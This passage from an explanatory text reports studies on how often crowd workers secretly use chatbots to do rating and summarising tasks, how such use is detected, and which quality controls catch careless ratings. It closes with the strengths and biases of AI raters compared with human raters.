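A rater can also avoid the tedium by having a chatbot do the work. In *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West (2023) made an early estimate of how often crowd workers did this. In June 2023, they paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk (MTurk), a marketplace for small online tasks, $1 to summarise a medical abstract in about 100 words. They expected a summary to take around four minutes, so a worker who finished one in a minute with ChatGPT would earn four times as much per hour.

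The researchers trained a classifier on summaries people wrote before ChatGPT existed and on others ChatGPT wrote for the study. It was right 97% to 99% of the time on test examples. They applied it to 46 new summaries from 44 workers. It labelled 21 (46%) as AI-written at a threshold of 50% probability, and 15 (33%) at 98%. Keystroke records gave some support, since five summaries were typed without any pasting and the classifier labelled all five as human-written.

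With so few summaries, sampling error alone could put the lower estimate anywhere from 20% to 45% and the higher one from 31% to 61%. The researchers also chose a task that is laborious for people and easy for a chatbot, so the result is weak evidence about AI use on other tasks.

A larger follow-up on Prolific, a website that recruits people for research, found a similar rate of AI use, about a third. *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work* (Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2023) reports a second experiment there, in which directly asking workers not to use AI and showing the text as an image cut estimated use from 27.6% to 15.9%. The AI-written summaries kept more of the essential keywords but were more alike.

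More recent evidence suggests that AI use is much rarer across ordinary research tasks. In *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated*, Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) matched the ChatGPT histories of 408 Prolific workers with 712,930 tasks they did between December 2022 and February 2026. About 68% of the workers had used ChatGPT on at least one task, but only 1% of the tasks involved it. Just 21 workers accounted for 64% of the assisted tasks.

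The true rate could be higher, because three-quarters of these workers also used other chatbots, whose records the researchers didn't collect, and because people who agree to share their chat histories may be more honest than others. It could also be lower, because the researchers chose people who used ChatGPT at least weekly.

Suspected AI use differs greatly between platforms. In mid-2025, Xu and Malkin (2026), in *A Penny for Your Prompts*, ran the same five-minute survey on two platforms. They flagged 8% of 50 participants on Prolific and 84% of 49 on MTurk for AI use, mainly based on suspicious copying and pasting and participants' own admissions. They could not be certain who had used AI, and many of the MTurk participants had closely related internet addresses, so some may have been working together.

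Neither study clearly shows that boredom leads people to use AI. Sehgal and colleagues found more AI use on longer tasks, but Xu and Malkin flagged only 2% of the people who took a ten-minute version of their survey on Prolific. The difference from 8% could be due to chance, and ten minutes may be too short for boredom to build up.

### How well can anyone detect it?

Pasting is a useful clue to AI use when the answer is a paragraph, and wording can help too. When Xu and Malkin asked people the shape of a red ball, 80% of the suspected AI users called it a sphere or spherical, while most of the others wrote "round" or "circle". Two researchers who judged the written answers by eye missed 11 people whom the other signs had flagged. Speed wasn't a good clue, since the suspected AI users didn't finish faster than the others.

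When a rater only picks the better of two answers, there is no writing to check for signs of AI use. Sehgal and colleagues found that about half of the AI-assisted tasks involved fixed formats such as choices and ratings, which Prolific's detector for AI-written answers doesn't cover. A rater who asks a chatbot which answer is better is therefore harder to catch than one who has it write a critique.

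Companies that train AI systems have the same problem. Cox obtained instructions telling people who review OpenAI contractors' work not to use AI detection tools, because the tools are unreliable. The reviewers look instead for signs such as repetitive wording and very fast work. Several contractors have lost their jobs over AI use, but nobody has published the share of training ratings that come from AI. The 1% figure from Prolific may not apply here, because rating answers for weeks is a different job from filling in occasional surveys.

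### What quality controls catch

Known-answer items work like the planted threats in baggage screening. The company mixes in pairs of answers where it already knows which is better. A rater who clicks at random has less than a one-in-a-thousand chance of getting ten such pairs right.

Hosking and colleagues used items in which one answer had been written for a different prompt. Raters scored that answer lower more than 97% of the time, so nearly all of them were paying some attention. Yet crowd workers recruited in a similar way for the confidence experiment missed factual errors. An obviously irrelevant answer tests whether raters are reading, but not whether they check facts. To catch a preference for long or confident answers, some test items must include a long, confident answer known to be wrong.

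Repeated items show whether a rater makes the same choice twice. Someone who clicks at random will repeat only about half of their choices, but someone who always picks the longer answer will repeat all of them. Repeats can also reveal standards that drift over time. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends calibration tasks and periodic audits to address this drift.

Agreement between raters can be even more misleading. Suppose the raters in the earlier example judge many pairs, and the longer answer is worse in half of them.

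| Raters | Correct choices | How often two raters agree |
|---|---|---|
| All careful | 70% | 58% |
| Two in five choose at random | 62% | 53% |
| Two in five always choose the longer answer | 62% | 61% |

Careless raters make the same number of mistakes whether they choose at random or follow a shared habit. Random choices lower agreement between raters, but a shared habit raises it above the level for careful raters, so a manager who monitored only agreement would think the work had improved.

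Low agreement between raters can show which judgements are difficult. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, Hosking and colleagues measured agreement of 0.94 on whether an answer refused the request, which is obvious at a glance, and 0.64 on whether it contained a factual error.

Withholding pay for careless work could discourage it, but this seldom happens. Sehgal and colleagues found that researchers approved payment for 99.6% of the AI-assisted tasks, nearly the same as for the others. Among the assisted tasks whose instructions were known to forbid AI, researchers approved all 60 for which they had made a payment decision. AI use was more common on better-paid tasks, so higher pay alone may not help. A trial registered by Kuruvila, Naidu and Song (2026), *Measuring Economic Determinants of AI Use in Online Data Markets*, tests how payments and performance bonuses affect AI use. It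 should give better evidence, but it has no results yet.

A few workers account for most of the AI use, so tracking each person's record across many tasks may work better than inspecting single answers. Without the 21 heaviest users, the rate of AI use in Sehgal and colleagues' data would fall from 1% to 0.4%.

### Replacing bored people with AI raters

Some raters are bored enough to use a chatbot secretly, so a company could save money by openly using one in their place. AI raters don't get tired, and they can be good at the job. Sehgal and colleagues used GPT-5.6 Luna to label 46,691 exchanges between workers and ChatGPT, which few people would want to read. Its answers on whether a task had received AI help matched a human researcher's in 88 of 100 cases.

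AI raters can also resist some influences better than people. *Label Over Logic?* (2026) found that labels showing whether a person or an AI wrote a comment swayed people's judgements of its logic more than AI systems' judgements. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* reports that chatbots outperformed people on nearly all measures of survey quality in a study funded by Prolific. That supports the case for AI raters, but it also means ordinary attention checks won't expose a worker who uses a chatbot.

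An AI rater can be consistently wrong. *Cheems* (2025) reports that GPT-4o, an older model, tended to prefer whichever answer came later, while people showed no significant preference for position. A company can largely cancel out this bias by showing each pair in both orders, but that doesn't remove a preference for length. Both GPT-4o and the human raters favoured moderately longer answers.

A thousand ratings from one AI system are much less informative than a thousand from people who work independently, because the system tends to repeat the same mistake. Human raters who share habits have the same problem to a lesser degree, and an AI agent reviewing its own code poses a similar risk. Using several AI systems helps only to the extent that their mistakes differ.

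People therefore still need to rate a random sample, preferably without seeing the AI system's choices, because seeing them might make the raters relax, as the circuit-board inspectors seem to have done. The sample has to be fairly large, because with 88 matches in 100, the true rate of agreement could be from about 80% to 93%. Even perfect agreement would be only partly reassuring if the people and the AI system both prefer long answers, so the raters need enough time to check the facts.
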